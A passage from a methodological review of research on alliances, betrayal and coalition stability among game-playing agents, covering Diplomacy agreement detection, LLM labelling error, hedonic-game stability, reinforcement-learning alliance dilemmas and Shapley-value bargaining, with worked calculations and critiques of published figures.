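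Kulkarni and colleagues labelled five games by hand to train and test the method. Only 444 of 16,962 cases contained an agreement, so a detector that never reported one would be right 97% of the time. Precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real agreements found) are therefore more informative than accuracy. The published precision and recall imply the following counts.

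| Method | Found per 100 real agreements | False alarms per 100 real agreements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o asked directly | 47 | 134 |
| Classifier on predicted moves | 45 | 60 |
| Both combined | 48 | 28 |

Even the combined method misses half the agreements. The test set was a fifth of the labelled data and contained perhaps 90 agreements, so these figures are rough.

These errors affect any betrayal rate calculated from the detected agreements. In the full set of 140 games, the combined method detected 11,008 agreements, and players made the agreed move in 8,344 of them, or 76%. If precision stays at 63%, 37% of these "agreements" never existed. The share of real agreements that players kept could then be anywhere from 62%, if players made the predicted move in every false detection, to 100%. The missed agreements may also differ from the detected ones, for instance by being vaguer and easier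 to break.

Kulkarni and colleagues then tried to predict which agreements players would honour. For each player, they multiplied the agreement's strategic value by the player's estimated belief that the partner would comply, then multiplied the two players' scores together. They used this combined score to rank each agreement against alternatives for the same units, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. In the automatically labelled games, honoured agreements averaged 0.74 and violated ones 0.26. With strategic value alone, the averages were 0.36 and 0.37, so the improvement came from estimating compliance. However, the Cicero model that supplied this estimate had also helped to detect the agreements, so the test is not fully independent. The gap was wider in the hand-labelled games, but there were far fewer cases.

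These checks are needed even when players sound friendly. Niculae and colleagues found that players about to betray a friend expressed more positive sentiment than players in comparable friendships that lasted.

Many experimenters now ask a language model to label each message as a promise, a threat or an alliance proposal. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how labelling errors affect a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Conclusions were wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models and about half with small models. Missed effects were more common than false positives. But by choosing among models and a few rewordings of the prompt, a researcher could get a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where no effect existed.

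Newer models probably label better, but labelling performance accounted for only 8% of the variation in risk that Baumann and colleagues could explain, and prompt design for less than 1%. Results near the threshold of statistical significance were the least reliable. The false positive rate was around 10% with 100 human labels alone, but 30% to 40% when human and model labels were mixed without a statistical correction. People should therefore label a random sample of messages without seeing the model's answers, and the study should report precision and recall for each category. If agreements are rare, the sample should include extra messages that the model flagged, because a random sample will contain too few of them to measure precision.

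### Nash, individual and core stability

Once the experimenter knows who is allied with whom, it is possible to ask whether anyone has a reason to leave. Theorists usually study this in a hedonic game, in which each player belongs to one group and cares only about who else is in it. *Testing Stability Properties in Graphical Hedonic Games* (2018) gives the standard definitions. A division of the players into groups is:

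- Nash-stable if no single player would prefer to move to another group or be alone,
- individually stable if any player who would prefer to move would make someone in the new group worse off, and
- core-stable if no set of players could form a group of their own that every one of them prefers.

In the earlier three-player example, any two players can win a prize of 1. If the members of a winning group always share equally, each member of a pair gets 1/2, each member of a trio gets 1/3, and a player alone gets nothing. The trio is Nash-stable, because anyone who left would be alone, but it is not core-stable, because any two members would do better as a pair. If A and B form a pair, the division is not Nash-stable, because C would like to join them. It is individually stable, because A and B would lose by admitting C, and core-stable, because A and B already have the most any group can give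 them.

*Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games* (2018) shows with a five-player game that neither Nash stability nor core stability implies the other. The strict core, one of the concepts in *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (2012), also requires that no regrouping could make some of its members better off and leave the others no worse off. It is empty in the example because A could switch from B to C without losing anything. Agents that choose at random when indifferent would keep breaking up pairs that count as core-stable.

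The choice of stability definition should depend on the rules of the experiment. Nash stability fits a game where agents can enter any group without permission, individual stability fits one where the group's members must admit them, and core stability fits one where several agents can plan a joint exit. None of these definitions fits Diplomacy well, because players can belong to several overlapping alliances.

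### Betrayal rates and time to first betrayal

Behavioural measures do not require the experimenter to know what the players prefer. The simplest is the betrayal rate, which depends heavily on whether betrayals are counted per promise, per alliance or per round. These rates can rank the same agents differently, because an agent that makes few promises can break most of them and still have a low rate per round.

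*DSGBench* (2025), a collection of strategy games for language-model agents, measures alliance stability as the share of game time that a player spends in alliances. A player with one long alliance can therefore score the same as a player who changes partners every few turns. Averages also hide changes over time. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), a GPT model broke its commitments in an average of 26% of rounds in one game and 29% in another. Over ten rounds, however, the rate fell from 97% to 5% in the first game and rose from 10% to 33% in the second.

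Time until the first betrayal captures this difference, but many games end with the alliance intact. Dropping those alliances makes agents look less loyal than they are, and treating them as permanent makes agents look more loyal. Medical statisticians face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies their methods to language models. If $n_s$ alliances are intact and under observation at the start of round $s$, and $d_s$ of them end in betrayal during that round, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share that survive past round $t$ is

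$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{s\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_s}{n_s}\right).$$

Suppose two of ten alliances end in betrayal in round one, four other games then finish without betrayal, and two of the remaining four alliances end in betrayal in round two. The raw betrayal rate is 40%, but the estimated survival rate is $0.8\times0.5=0.4$, so the estimated chance of betrayal by the end of round two is 60%. The method assumes that alliances in the games that finished early were as prone to betrayal as the others. This fails if, for example, games tend to end just when a player is about to betray its partner.

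The risk that an alliance ends in a given round can also change with the alliance's age. Niculae and colleagues put the chance that a friendship ends at 35% after two seasons and 23% after ten or more. The drop may occur because trust grows with time, or because weaker friendships end early and only the stronger ones remain.

### A stability rate based on asking agents

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran 2,400 episodes of coalition formation with language models. Each episode had six agents, two each from GPT-4, Claude-3 and Llama-3, with different scores for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. The agents formed groups to answer a question. In each round, agents reported whether they would prefer to be in another group, and the program let one of them move. An episode counted as unstable if agents still preferred to move after 30 rounds. At the end, every agent was asked about each alternative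 group three times, and the majority answer was taken as its preference. The division counted as Nash-stable if no agent preferred to move.

When agents were asked a direct question, 41.8% of episodes ended in a Nash-stable division. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers, raised the rate to 58.4%. A structured prompt that told agents to compare the groups' skills, value and coordination costs raised it to 73.2%. Each condition had 400 episodes, but these were 200 questions run twice with the models' randomness set to zero, so the second runs may have added little information.

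Guo, Wu and Yiu explain the differences by consistency, meaning how often an agent gives the same answer when asked again. They divide an episode into $K$ decisions, of which $K_c$ are close calls. If agents answer close calls consistently with probability $p$ and easy ones with probability $p_e$, and all decisions are independent, then

$$\Pr(\text{Nash-stable})\ \ge\ p^{K_c}\,p_e^{\,K-K_c}\,\gamma,$$

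where $\gamma$ is the chance that consistent agents reach a stable division. For the structured prompt they use $0.86^5\times0.98^{10}\times0.90\approx0.35$, well below the observed 73.2%. The value of 0.90 comes from the experiment itself; their theoretical minimum for $\gamma$, 0.38, would lower the bound to 14%. With the same other inputs, the direct question's consistency of 0.64 gives a bound of 8%. The bound therefore rises more than fourfold between the two prompts, while the observed rate rises by a factor of 1.75. The data agree with the bound but do not show that stability follows this formula.

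Across five conditions, consistency predicts the stability rate almost perfectly. But both are measured by asking agents which group they prefer, so an agent that always answered "stay" would be perfectly consistent and would never destabilise a group, however bad the group was for it.

The published value function makes it possible to check whether agents were right to stay. A group's value is its mean capability, taking the best member's score on each skill, minus a coordination cost that grows with size. The members share it equally, so each member of a group $S$ receives

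$$u(S)=\frac{\bar c(S)-0.15\,|S|^{1.3}}{|S|}.$$

In the paper's three-agent example, staying alone is the stable outcome. An agent gets about 0.31 alone and 0.10 in a pair. The cost of acting alone is 0.15, so a payoff of 0.31 corresponds to a mean capability of 0.46. The cost for a pair is $0.15\times2^{1.3}\approx0.37$, so a mean capability of about 0.57 gives each agent $(0.57-0.37)/2=0.10$.

In the six-agent experiment, agents would also earn more alone than in any group. Alone, they would earn between 0.51 and 0.57. The best possible pair, a GPT-4 agent with a Claude-3 agent, has a mean capability of 0.75 and gives each member $(0.75-0.37)/2=0.19$. Larger groups do worse, and groups of four have negative value. The result holds however a question weights the skills, because even a pair with perfect scores would earn only 0.32 each, while the lowest single score in the experiment, 0.55,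 yields 0.40 alone.

The only stable division under the printed formula is therefore one in which every agent is alone, whether stability means Nash, individual or core stability. Yet the groups had 2.1 members on average. The baselines do not fit the formula either. Six agents can divide into groups in 203 ways, so a division chosen uniformly at random would be stable about 0.5% of the time, but Guo, Wu and Yiu report 28.3%. In an episode they present as a success, a GPT-4 agent that is on its own joins two others because the group's skills are broader, although its payoff under the formula falls from 0.57 to 0.04.

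Either the experiment used different values from the printed ones, or the 73.2% figure measures how often agents stop asking to move, regardless of what their groups are worth to them. In both cases, the figure is not evidence that language models form coalitions in their members' interests.

The number of agents is also uncertain. *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis by Guo (2026), reports the same three percentages but attributes them to games with 4, 8 and 16 agents. The joint paper reports stability of 82.3% with four agents and 64.8% with eight, as part of a steady decline from four agents to ten. If the three sizes in the thesis were weighted equally, games with 16 agents would need a rate of 72.5% to produce the 73.2% average, which is higher than the rate for eight.

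Other studies cast doubt on whether agents' answers predict what they do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) estimated models' preferences from standard economic questionnaires and from their choices in three social dilemmas. The questionnaire estimates did not consistently predict behaviour in the dilemmas, but estimates from one dilemma helped predict choices in the others. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models often fail to choose the best move given their beliefs, including beliefs they state.

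A stronger version of the coalition experiment would tie each agent's reward to its share of the group's value and list acting alone as an option, along with its payoff. Agents could then leave during the task, and the experimenter could count how many left and how many would have gained by leaving.

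## Training reinforcement learners to form alliances

Agents that learn independently usually don't form alliances, so experimenters often have no alliance whose stability they can measure. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) began the research on why these agents fail to form alliances and how to train agents that do, using games small enough to check by hand.

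### The alliance dilemma

Take a three-player game and hold one player's strategy fixed. The other two now face a two-player game in which each can cooperate with the other or defect. Let $R$ be what each earns if both cooperate and $P$ what each earns if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns $T$ and the cooperator $S$. Hughes and colleagues call this an alliance dilemma if

$$R>P,\qquad R>S,\qquad\text{and either } T>R \text{ or } P>S.$$

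The motive to defect is greed if $T>R$, and fear that the other player will defect if $P>S$. The dilemma is strict if $2R>T+S$ as well, so that the pair would do worse by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating.

To see how often such dilemmas occur, Hughes and colleagues generated 1,000 symmetric three-player games. Each player chooses 0 or 1, and the payoffs add up to 1. If all three choose the same action, each gets 1/3. If one player differs from the other two, it gets $p$ for a lone 1 or $q$ for a lone 0, and the others split the rest equally. Both $p$ and $q$ were chosen at random between 0 and 1. For each game, the researchers tried 11 fixed strategies for the third player, ranging from always 0 to always 1. In 54% of the games, at least one of these strategies put the other two in an alliance dilemma.

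The inequalities imply that a dilemma exists when $p$ and $q$ are both above 1/3 or both below it. For uniform random values, the probability of this is exactly $\tfrac49+\tfrac19=\tfrac59$, or about 56%. The dilemma is strict only when both are below 1/3, which happens in 11% of games. Given this calculation, the 12% that Hughes and colleagues report must be a share of all games, although their wording seems to mean a share of the games with a dilemma. These figures describe one family of two-action games and don't indicate how common alliance dilemmas are elsewhere.

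### How gradient learning misses the alliance

Two extreme cases show what goes wrong. In Odd One Out ($p=q=1$), a player who differs from the other two takes the whole prize. In Matching ($p=q=0$), that player gets nothing and the other two split the prize equally. The paper's main text gives other values of $p$ and $q$, which do not produce these games under its own payoff table. Suppose the third player always chooses 0, and call the other two A and B.

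| Game | Cooperating means choosing | $R$ | $T$ | $S$ | $P$ | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd One Out | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Greed |
| Matching | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | Fear |

A policy-gradient learner raises the probability of whichever action has earned more on average. In Matching, let $d$ be the probability that B cooperates. A earns $d/2$ by cooperating and $d/2+(1-d)/3$ by defecting, so defecting earns more unless B is certain to cooperate, and the same is true for B. Unless they start in the alliance, both agents gradually learn to copy the third player, and each ends up with 1/3 instead of 1/2.

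In Odd One Out, if B cooperates with probability $m$, A earns an average of $m/3$ by cooperating and $m$ by defecting. So both agents drift towards defection, and the third player then wins every game. A and B would each average 3/8 if they both cooperated three quarters of the time, and 1/2 if they took turns being the odd one out.

Hughes and colleagues also found that small differences in the starting point or learning rate greatly changed how the two agents' behavior developed in this game. The payoffs may explain this, since A's incentive to change is proportional to $m$ and A therefore almost stops learning once B has almost stopped cooperating. If B learns faster, A can get stuck cooperating while B takes the whole prize. An experimenter who runs only one random seed might mistake this outcome for a settled hierarchy.

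### Gifting

Gifting is a longer game that poses the same problem. Each of the three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must give a chip of its own colour to another player or discard it. After 15 turns, whoever holds the most chips, regardless of colour, wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first share it.

Suppose each player has one chip left, nobody has received any, and the third player is going to discard. If A and B exchange chips, they tie and get 1/2 each. If only A gives, B wins outright. If both discard, all three draw and get 1/3. That makes $R=1/2$, $T=1$, $S=0$ and $P=1/3$, so both greed and fear are present.

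Across ten training runs, three independent learners soon stopped giving and discarded everything, so the game ended in a three-way draw. Hughes and colleagues then replaced one learner with a bot that copied the first learner's moves. The first learner learned to give and shared the prize with the bot. The game and the learning algorithm hadn't changed, so the partner's reciprocity must have made the difference. The remaining learner got nothing whatever it did, and its choices began to fluctuate at random. Some of those random moves would have been gifts, but not attempts to win a partner.

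### Learning to sign contracts

Hughes and colleagues next let agents make contracts. At every step, each agent could name a partner, the move it wanted from that partner and the move it promised in return. If two agents' proposals matched, the program blocked all their other moves, which made the agreement binding. Other researchers later extended this idea to Diplomacy.

When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, those two consistently shared the prize and shut out the third. This shows that enforcement makes an alliance possible, but each agent had only one eligible partner. When all three could sign, rewards kept fluctuating as agents competed for a place in the winning pair. The agents also discarded fewer chips and signed more contracts. In 50 games after training, agents that signed more gifting contracts ended with more chips. This correlation is almost automatic, because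 a contract to exchange chips gives one to each signatory.

In another version, the program penalized broken promises instead of preventing them. An agent that signed a contract had six steps to make the promised move, and lost 1 point if it failed. An ally that would otherwise get 1/2 can gain at most another 1/2 by betraying its partner, so a penalty of 1 should remove the incentive. Testing smaller penalties could show how much enforcement an alliance needs.

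Early in training, agents move almost at random and break most of their contracts, so they learn that signing leads to punishment. By the time they play well enough to keep a promise, they have stopped signing. To prevent this, Hughes and colleagues repeatedly chose a random contract for two agents without one and made each agent propose it with a probability of at least 0.5. They switched this off during evaluation.

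The agents first signed contracts in which both promised to discard, which they would have done anyway. Later they learned to sign contracts to exchange chips, and games ended with two agents getting 1/2 each and the third getting nothing. The agents exchanged fewer chips than under binding contracts, probably because they did not always keep their promises.

### Random and uncertain social preferences

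A contract in Gifting can specify a single move, but contracts are hard to write for games where helping an ally takes a long series of actions. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, trained agents to form alliances without contracts. During training, each agent's reward depended to varying degrees on the other agents' rewards. Baker then tested the agents with purely selfish rewards.

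At the start of each training episode, the program divides the agents into random groups. If $r_j$ is the reward that agent $j$ earns in the game, agent $i$ learns from

$$\tilde r_i=\sum_j T_{ij}\,r_j,\qquad \sum_j T_{ij}=1,$$

where the weights $T_{ij}$ are random within a group and zero outside it. Each agent sees only a noisy copy of the weights. It knows how noisy its own copy is, but the noise differs from agent to agent. An agent that cannot be sure whether another shares its interests has to judge by how the other behaves. For the test, Baker set each agent's weight on its own reward to 1 and removed the noise.

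In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that had a 10% chance of ending after each round, selfish learners defected throughout, while Baker's agents learned to cooperate with each other. His agents also defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This comparison let him distinguish reciprocity from a habit of cooperating with everyone.

Baker removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered.

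- When both agents saw the same noisy weights with the same noise level, they ended up defecting.
- When they had the same noise level but saw different noisy weights, they cooperated, often even with the program that always defected.
- When agents shared rewards almost equally within groups and saw the weights without noise, reciprocity never appeared.
- Reciprocity was much more stable when each agent had a 10% chance of being replaced by an earlier version from the same training run.

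The noise did not matter everywhere. In two games about managing a common resource, random preferences alone were enough to produce cooperation.

Baker also tested whether agents could learn from watching others. Two of three agents, chosen at random, played each round while the third watched. More often than not, agents trained with noise treated a player they had never met according to how it had behaved towards others, while selfish agents and agents trained without noise did not. Agents had more difficulty remembering an earlier partner. After building a good relationship with one player, an agent cooperated with it up to 60% more than with a known defector, but only in some runs.

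### Teams that form during play

In Prisoner's Buddy, five agents each choose one other agent or sit the round out. Two agents that choose each other get 2 points each. An agent whose choice is not returned loses 2 points, and the agent it chose gains 1. Suppose Alice and Bob are a pair, and Eve offers to join Alice. If Alice switches to Eve while Bob still chooses Alice, Alice gets 2 points for pairing with Eve and 1 for Bob's choice, and Bob loses 2.

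Selfish learners formed no teams and earned nothing. When everyone chooses at random, an agent's choice of partner is reciprocated only a quarter of the time, so choosing loses points on average and sitting out looks better. Baker's agents did form pairs, which often lasted most of the episode. These pairs were more stable when training divided the agents into groups than when every agent shared some reward with every other. Agents also had four unscored steps between rounds to signal their choices, which must have made it easier to find a partner.

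In Oasis, a more demanding test, three agents with simulated bodies move around an arena where they can eat food and attack one another, but there is only enough food for two. An agent gets 1 point for each step it survives. If it dies, it loses 100 points and is out of the game for 100 steps. Among selfish learners, deaths were spread fairly evenly. Among agents trained with uncertain preferences, one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, which Baker interprets as a coalition of two keeping the third away from the food.

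That interpretation is plausible, but the distribution of deaths is indirect evidence. Two agents could each drive off the weakest competitor without any loyalty to each other. A stricter test would be to injure one of the two and see whether the other still sided with it when the third returned at full health. Baker describes this dilemma but does not measure it separately. His agents also received less reward than agents assigned to fixed teams of two and one, so they had not learned to use the alliance fully. Training was also compute-intensive, with about 3.8 million episodes for every 1,000 iterations.

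### Predicting partners and assigning teams

In *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had four agents hunt on a grid, where a hare was worth 1 point to a lone hunter and a stag was worth 10, shared by two or more. Each agent estimated whether the others were after stags or hares, predicted their moves, and searched ahead for its best response. It updated its estimates during and between episodes.

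Huang and colleagues placed one such agent with three unfamiliar partners for 2,400 steps. They scored it relative to an agent trained at length with the same partners, whose reward was set to 1. In the game with two stags, the agent scored 0.99 with ordinary self-interested learners, while a variant that predicted moves without inferring goals scored 0.85. With three partners that always hunted hares, the full agent scored only 0.36, though no other method tested did better. Giving up on an unhelpful partner therefore seems to be the harder skill.

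In one episode, a greedy agent's share of a stag was three times that of either of two others. Each of the two would get 2.5 points by hunting with only the greedy agent, but 5 by hunting with the other. They moved back and forth until the greedy agent guessed their direction wrong, then went to a stag without it. Huang and colleagues call this an "alliance of the disadvantaged", but they show only one episode and don't report how often such alliances formed. The game divided each stag automatically on capture, so neither agent had to trust the other to share. The episode is therefore better evidence of partner choice than of a solution to the alliance dilemma.

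Researchers can also assign teams so that agents don't have to find partners. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, divided learners into teams whose members shared rewards equally. In one game, six agents had to clean a river so that apples would grow, but only picking apples earned points. The agents earned more in two teams of three or three teams of two than when all six shared one reward. When divided into teams, the six typically settled on four pickers and two cleaners, whereas when they all shared one reward, there were usually two pickers and four cleaners. With three teams, one team tended to rely on the other two to clean.

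Radke and colleagues also had 30 agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma with random counterparts. Each agent could see its counterpart's team. An agent that cooperated lost 1 point and gave its counterpart a benefit. With five teams of six, agents always learned to cooperate with teammates. They defected against outsiders when the benefit was 2 points but cooperated with them when it was 5, even though defecting would have earned more. Radke and colleagues describe this as an emergent convention of cooperation. The agents may instead have failed to detect the advantage of defecting. Defecting saved 1 point, but team members shared their rewards, so each gained only a sixth of a point. The results of teammates' games would easily obscure such a small difference.

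### Choosing a partner

If agents can choose whom to play with, defectors may run out of partners. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) let each learner see everyone's last action and then pick a partner, who could not refuse, for one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. When agents were instead matched at random, they learned to defect and kept defecting.

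Agents that could choose their partners also began by defecting, because they had not yet learned whom to choose. They then learned to pick cooperators and exploit them. But because cooperators were chosen more often, they had more chances to profit from meeting each other and to learn to retaliate. After about 15,000 episodes, most agents cooperated, using something close to tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last action. If the researchers had stopped after 5,000 episodes, they would have concluded that partner choice encourages exploitation.

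A mathematical analysis by Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, shows what partner choice needs in order to work. In their model, a partner's cooperation is worth $b$, defecting gains an extra $c$, and each agent cooperates with a fixed probability until its next learning update. Two players stay together only if both cooperate. Over two rounds, the advantage of cooperating is

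$$\Delta G=b\,\mathrm{Var}(x)-2c,$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population. Keeping a cooperative partner is valuable only if a replacement would probably be worse, so cooperation can't spread among agents that all behave alike. Since the variance of a probability is at most 1/4, $b$ must be more than eight times $c$. (The paper gives four times, which does not follow from its formula.) Longer episodes relax this condition.

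Russell and colleagues also prove that the population ends in defection if partners always stay together or always separate. But their agents cannot respond to what a partner did before, so the proof does not rule out cooperation between permanent partners who use tit-for-tat.

Cooperation also depends on what agents know about each other. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, repeated the partner-choice experiment with 32 agents. When agents saw both a player's identity and its last action, fewer than 30% of interactions ended in mutual cooperation. With a history of five or ten actions, the figure rose above 50% and no longer differed clearly from the results without identities. Son and colleagues suggest that identities make learning easier for defectors than for cooperators, because a defector needs to learn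 how to exploit only one victim, while a popular cooperator has to learn to retaliate against many different players.

This is awkward for alliance experiments, because an agent has to recognise its ally. As a compromise, Baker gave each agent in a three-agent experiment a new random identity code every episode, so the others could follow its behaviour within an episode but could not learn a permanent response to its identity.

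### Choosing a training method

Binding contracts are useful for studying which agents join together, but not for studying whether agents can learn to trust each other. To study trust, an experimenter can train agents with social preferences or with partners that reciprocate, then test them without those preferences or partners.

| Training method | Sign of failure | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Binding contracts | Average rewards look equal while the winning pair keeps changing | Report who won and who got nothing in each game |
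| Contracts with penalties | Agents stop signing early, or promise only what they would do anyway | Force some signing during training, and count contracts by content |
| Random social preferences | Agents cooperate even with a player that always defects | Give each agent independent noise, and include earlier versions as opponents |
| A reciprocating bot | Cooperation disappears when a learner replaces the bot | Train with a wider range of partners |

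Hughes and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learners can adapt to a reciprocating partner but cannot develop reciprocity on their own. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) showed that plain learners can develop it if their training partners vary enough. The agents played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, half of them against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. The learners came to cooperate with each other without contracts or shared rewards. They went back to defecting when the researchers either removed the fixed strategies or told each agent what kind of opponent it faced.

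Weis and colleagues ran a series of smaller experiments to investigate how the result arose. Agents that met many different strategies learned to identify an opponent and adapt to it within a game. A second agent, trained against one of these agents, learned to extort it by steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two extorters met, each pushed the other towards cooperation, and further training strengthened the effect. Like Baker's noisy preferences, the random strategies forced agents to judge others by their behaviour.

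Contracts are now also used with language-model agents. In *CoopEval* (2026), players in social dilemmas propose contracts that attach a payment to each action, vote on the proposals and decide whether to accept the winning one. They can also delegate their move to a mediator.

The 2026 results leave the three-player problem open. Weis and colleagues used a two-player game, in which an agent can't leave its partner for someone else. In the partner-choice studies, pairs of agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma with no third player to ally against. A direct test would be to train two or three learners in Gifting, with a varied set of fixed strategies in the remaining seats. If three learners trained this way still discarded all their chips when they played each other, varied partners would not be enough to produce an alliance.

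## Comparing learned payoff splits with the Shapley value

Binding agreements let an experimenter study how learners divide the prize. Bachrach and colleagues trained agents to bargain under such agreements and found that their average shares came close to the Shapley value. The rules of the bargaining game explain this result at least as well as the idea that selfish learners discover fair division.

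### Running the comparison

A board is a set of weights and a quota that all players can see. In the game Propose-Accept, the program draws one player at random to name a winning coalition and divide the prize among its members in whole units. The split takes effect only if every invited player accepts. If anyone refuses, the program draws a new proposer with probability $p$; otherwise, the game ends and nobody gets anything.

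The experiment has four steps:

1. Draw five weights from a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1, and set the quota at 15. Discard boards on which all players have equal power. Keep 150 boards for training and 50 for testing.
2. Train five independent learners together for 500,000 games on the training boards.
3. Switch off learning and have the group play 5,000 games on each test board.
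4. Repeat with 200 new groups, average the share that each player on each board received, and plot the averages against the Shapley values.

Bachrach and colleagues departed from this procedure by using 20 boards for their Shapley plots instead of the 50 test boards, and the agents seem to have trained on the same 20. A replication should use held-out boards to test whether the agents can bargain with weights they have not seen before. Anyone replicating the study also has to choose $p$, because the paper gives no value for it, and this choice can change the predicted shares considerably.

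The second game, Team Patches, has no proposer. Five agents start near the centre of a 15-by-15 grid, walk to coloured patches and set the number of units they demand. The game ends when the agents on one patch have enough weight to win and their demands add up to no more than the prize. With a prize of 7 units, for instance, the agents with weights 7 and 8 can win by demanding 3 and 4, but if both demand 4 they have to keep bargaining. If the agents reach no agreement within 100 steps, they all get nothing.

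### How closely the shares matched

In both games, most of the average shares lay near the Shapley value. The main exceptions came from boards with very unequal power, where strong players earned more than weak ones, but by less than the Shapley value predicts. Bachrach and colleagues describe the correlation as strong but report no coefficient. A coefficient would do little to distinguish the Shapley value from rival predictions, since the weights themselves can correlate almost perfectly with the Shapley values. Reporting each prediction's average error would be more useful.

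The match looked even better when the researchers included boards with equal power, but this adds little evidence that the agents had learned about power. With weights drawn this way, on roughly 70% of boards any three players can win and no two can, so every player's Shapley value is 1/5. Agents that had learned nothing about power would also average 1/5 on these boards.

In the spatial game, an agent's share can depend heavily on details that the characteristic function leaves out. Bachrach and colleagues reduced the number of patches to two and moved the heaviest agent's starting point from right beside a patch to ten steps away, while the others still started fairly close to one. The heaviest agent's share dropped substantially because the others had time to reach an agreement before it arrived, but its Shapley value did not change. The original match with the Shapley value in Team Patches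 therefore depended on giving all the agents similar starting positions.

### Learners against scripted bots

Bachrach and colleagues also replaced one learner in each group with a scripted bot. One bot was programmed to seek a division of the prize in proportion to its partners' weights, and another in proportion to their Shapley values. The first earned 0.178 of the prize on average and the second 0.185, compared with 0.203 for a learner in a group without bots.

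The last figure cannot be a correct average over all the players, because five agents sharing one prize can average at most 0.2. It is possible for learners playing alongside a bot, since the other four can average up to 0.2055 if the bot earns 0.178. Either way, the learners' true advantage over the bots is probably slightly smaller than the published one.

The bots were also poor bargainers for reasons unrelated to how they wanted to share. Each chose a winning coalition at random, including ones with unnecessary members. If an offer exceeded the bot's target share by $g$, the bot accepted it with probability

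$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-5g}}.$$

The bot therefore rejected an offer exactly at its target half the time, and an offer 0.2 above its target 27% of the time. Other players had good reason to leave it out of their coalitions. Bachrach and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the acceptance rule might improve the bots. A fairer test of Shapley-based bargaining would use a bot that chooses the winning coalition that gives the smallest total share to its partners, and accepts any offer that meets its target.

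### Why the shares are too equal

The mismatch on unequal boards may arise because the agents' neural networks are too small to work out the Shapley value, which is hard to compute in large games. Bachrach and colleagues checked this by generating 3,000 boards, training a smaller network directly on the Shapley values for 80% of them, and testing it on the rest. Its predictions were closer to the Shapley values than the agents' shares had been.

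Later work supports this result in larger games. In *Neural Payoff Machines*, Cornelisse, Rood and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict Shapley values in voting games with 4 to 20 players, and the errors were small. One network trained on games with up to ten players also handled larger games.

In the second test, the bargaining agents received every player's Shapley value as part of their input. Their shares showed the same pattern as before, so the agents were not failing for lack of this information. Bachrach and colleagues suggest that the agents either could not find a strong strategy for the protocol or settled on a different outcome because they were all learning at once.

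A simpler possibility is that even perfect learners would end up with shares that differ from their Shapley values. An agent's reward is the number of units it wins, and knowing its Shapley value does not help it win more if the others will accept less than theirs. Testing this requires calculating the shares that perfect learners would reach under the protocol.

### Solving the game backwards

Bachrach and colleagues solved a version of Propose-Accept with a fixed number of rounds. In the last round, every player accepts a single unit, because the alternative is nothing. In earlier rounds, a player accepts one unit more than it expects to earn by refusing. Let $v_i^k$ be what player $i$ expects with $k$ rounds left, and $a_i^k$ the smallest offer it accepts. For $n$ players and a prize of $r$ units,

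$$a_i^k=v_i^{k-1}+1,\qquad v_i^k=\frac{1}{n}\bigl(r-g_i^k\bigr)+h_i^k\,a_i^k,\qquad v_i^0=0,$$

where $g_i^k$ is the cost of the cheapest partners with whom $i$ can win, and $h_i^k$ is the probability that another player proposes and invites $i$. Proposers choose at random between equally cheap coalitions.

With ten rounds, the equilibrium shares on the experiment's boards also correlated strongly with the Shapley values, so purely selfish players who reason perfectly would produce much the same plot as the trained agents. This is the paper's best evidence against reading the agents' match with the Shapley values as a sign of fairness.

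However, the equilibrium shares can vary widely with the number of rounds. Take the earlier example with weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, where the Shapley values are 30% for each large player and 13% for each small one. Applying the recursion round by round gives these shares:

| Rounds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each large player | 22% | 31% | 21% | 30% | 38% | 25% | 34% | 22% | 31% | 21% |
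| Each small player | 19% | 12% | 20% | 13% | 8% | 17% | 11% | 19% | 12% | 20% |

Bachrach and colleagues report shares of 31.5% and 12.4% for ten rounds, but the recursion gives those shares for nine. With a tenth round, large and small players earn almost the same, and the resemblance to the Shapley value disappears. The shares alternate because every proposer looks for the partners who will together accept the smallest share. When large players expect a lot, proposers choose small players instead. Large players then expect less, so with one more round proposers choose them again.

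### What the actual protocol predicts

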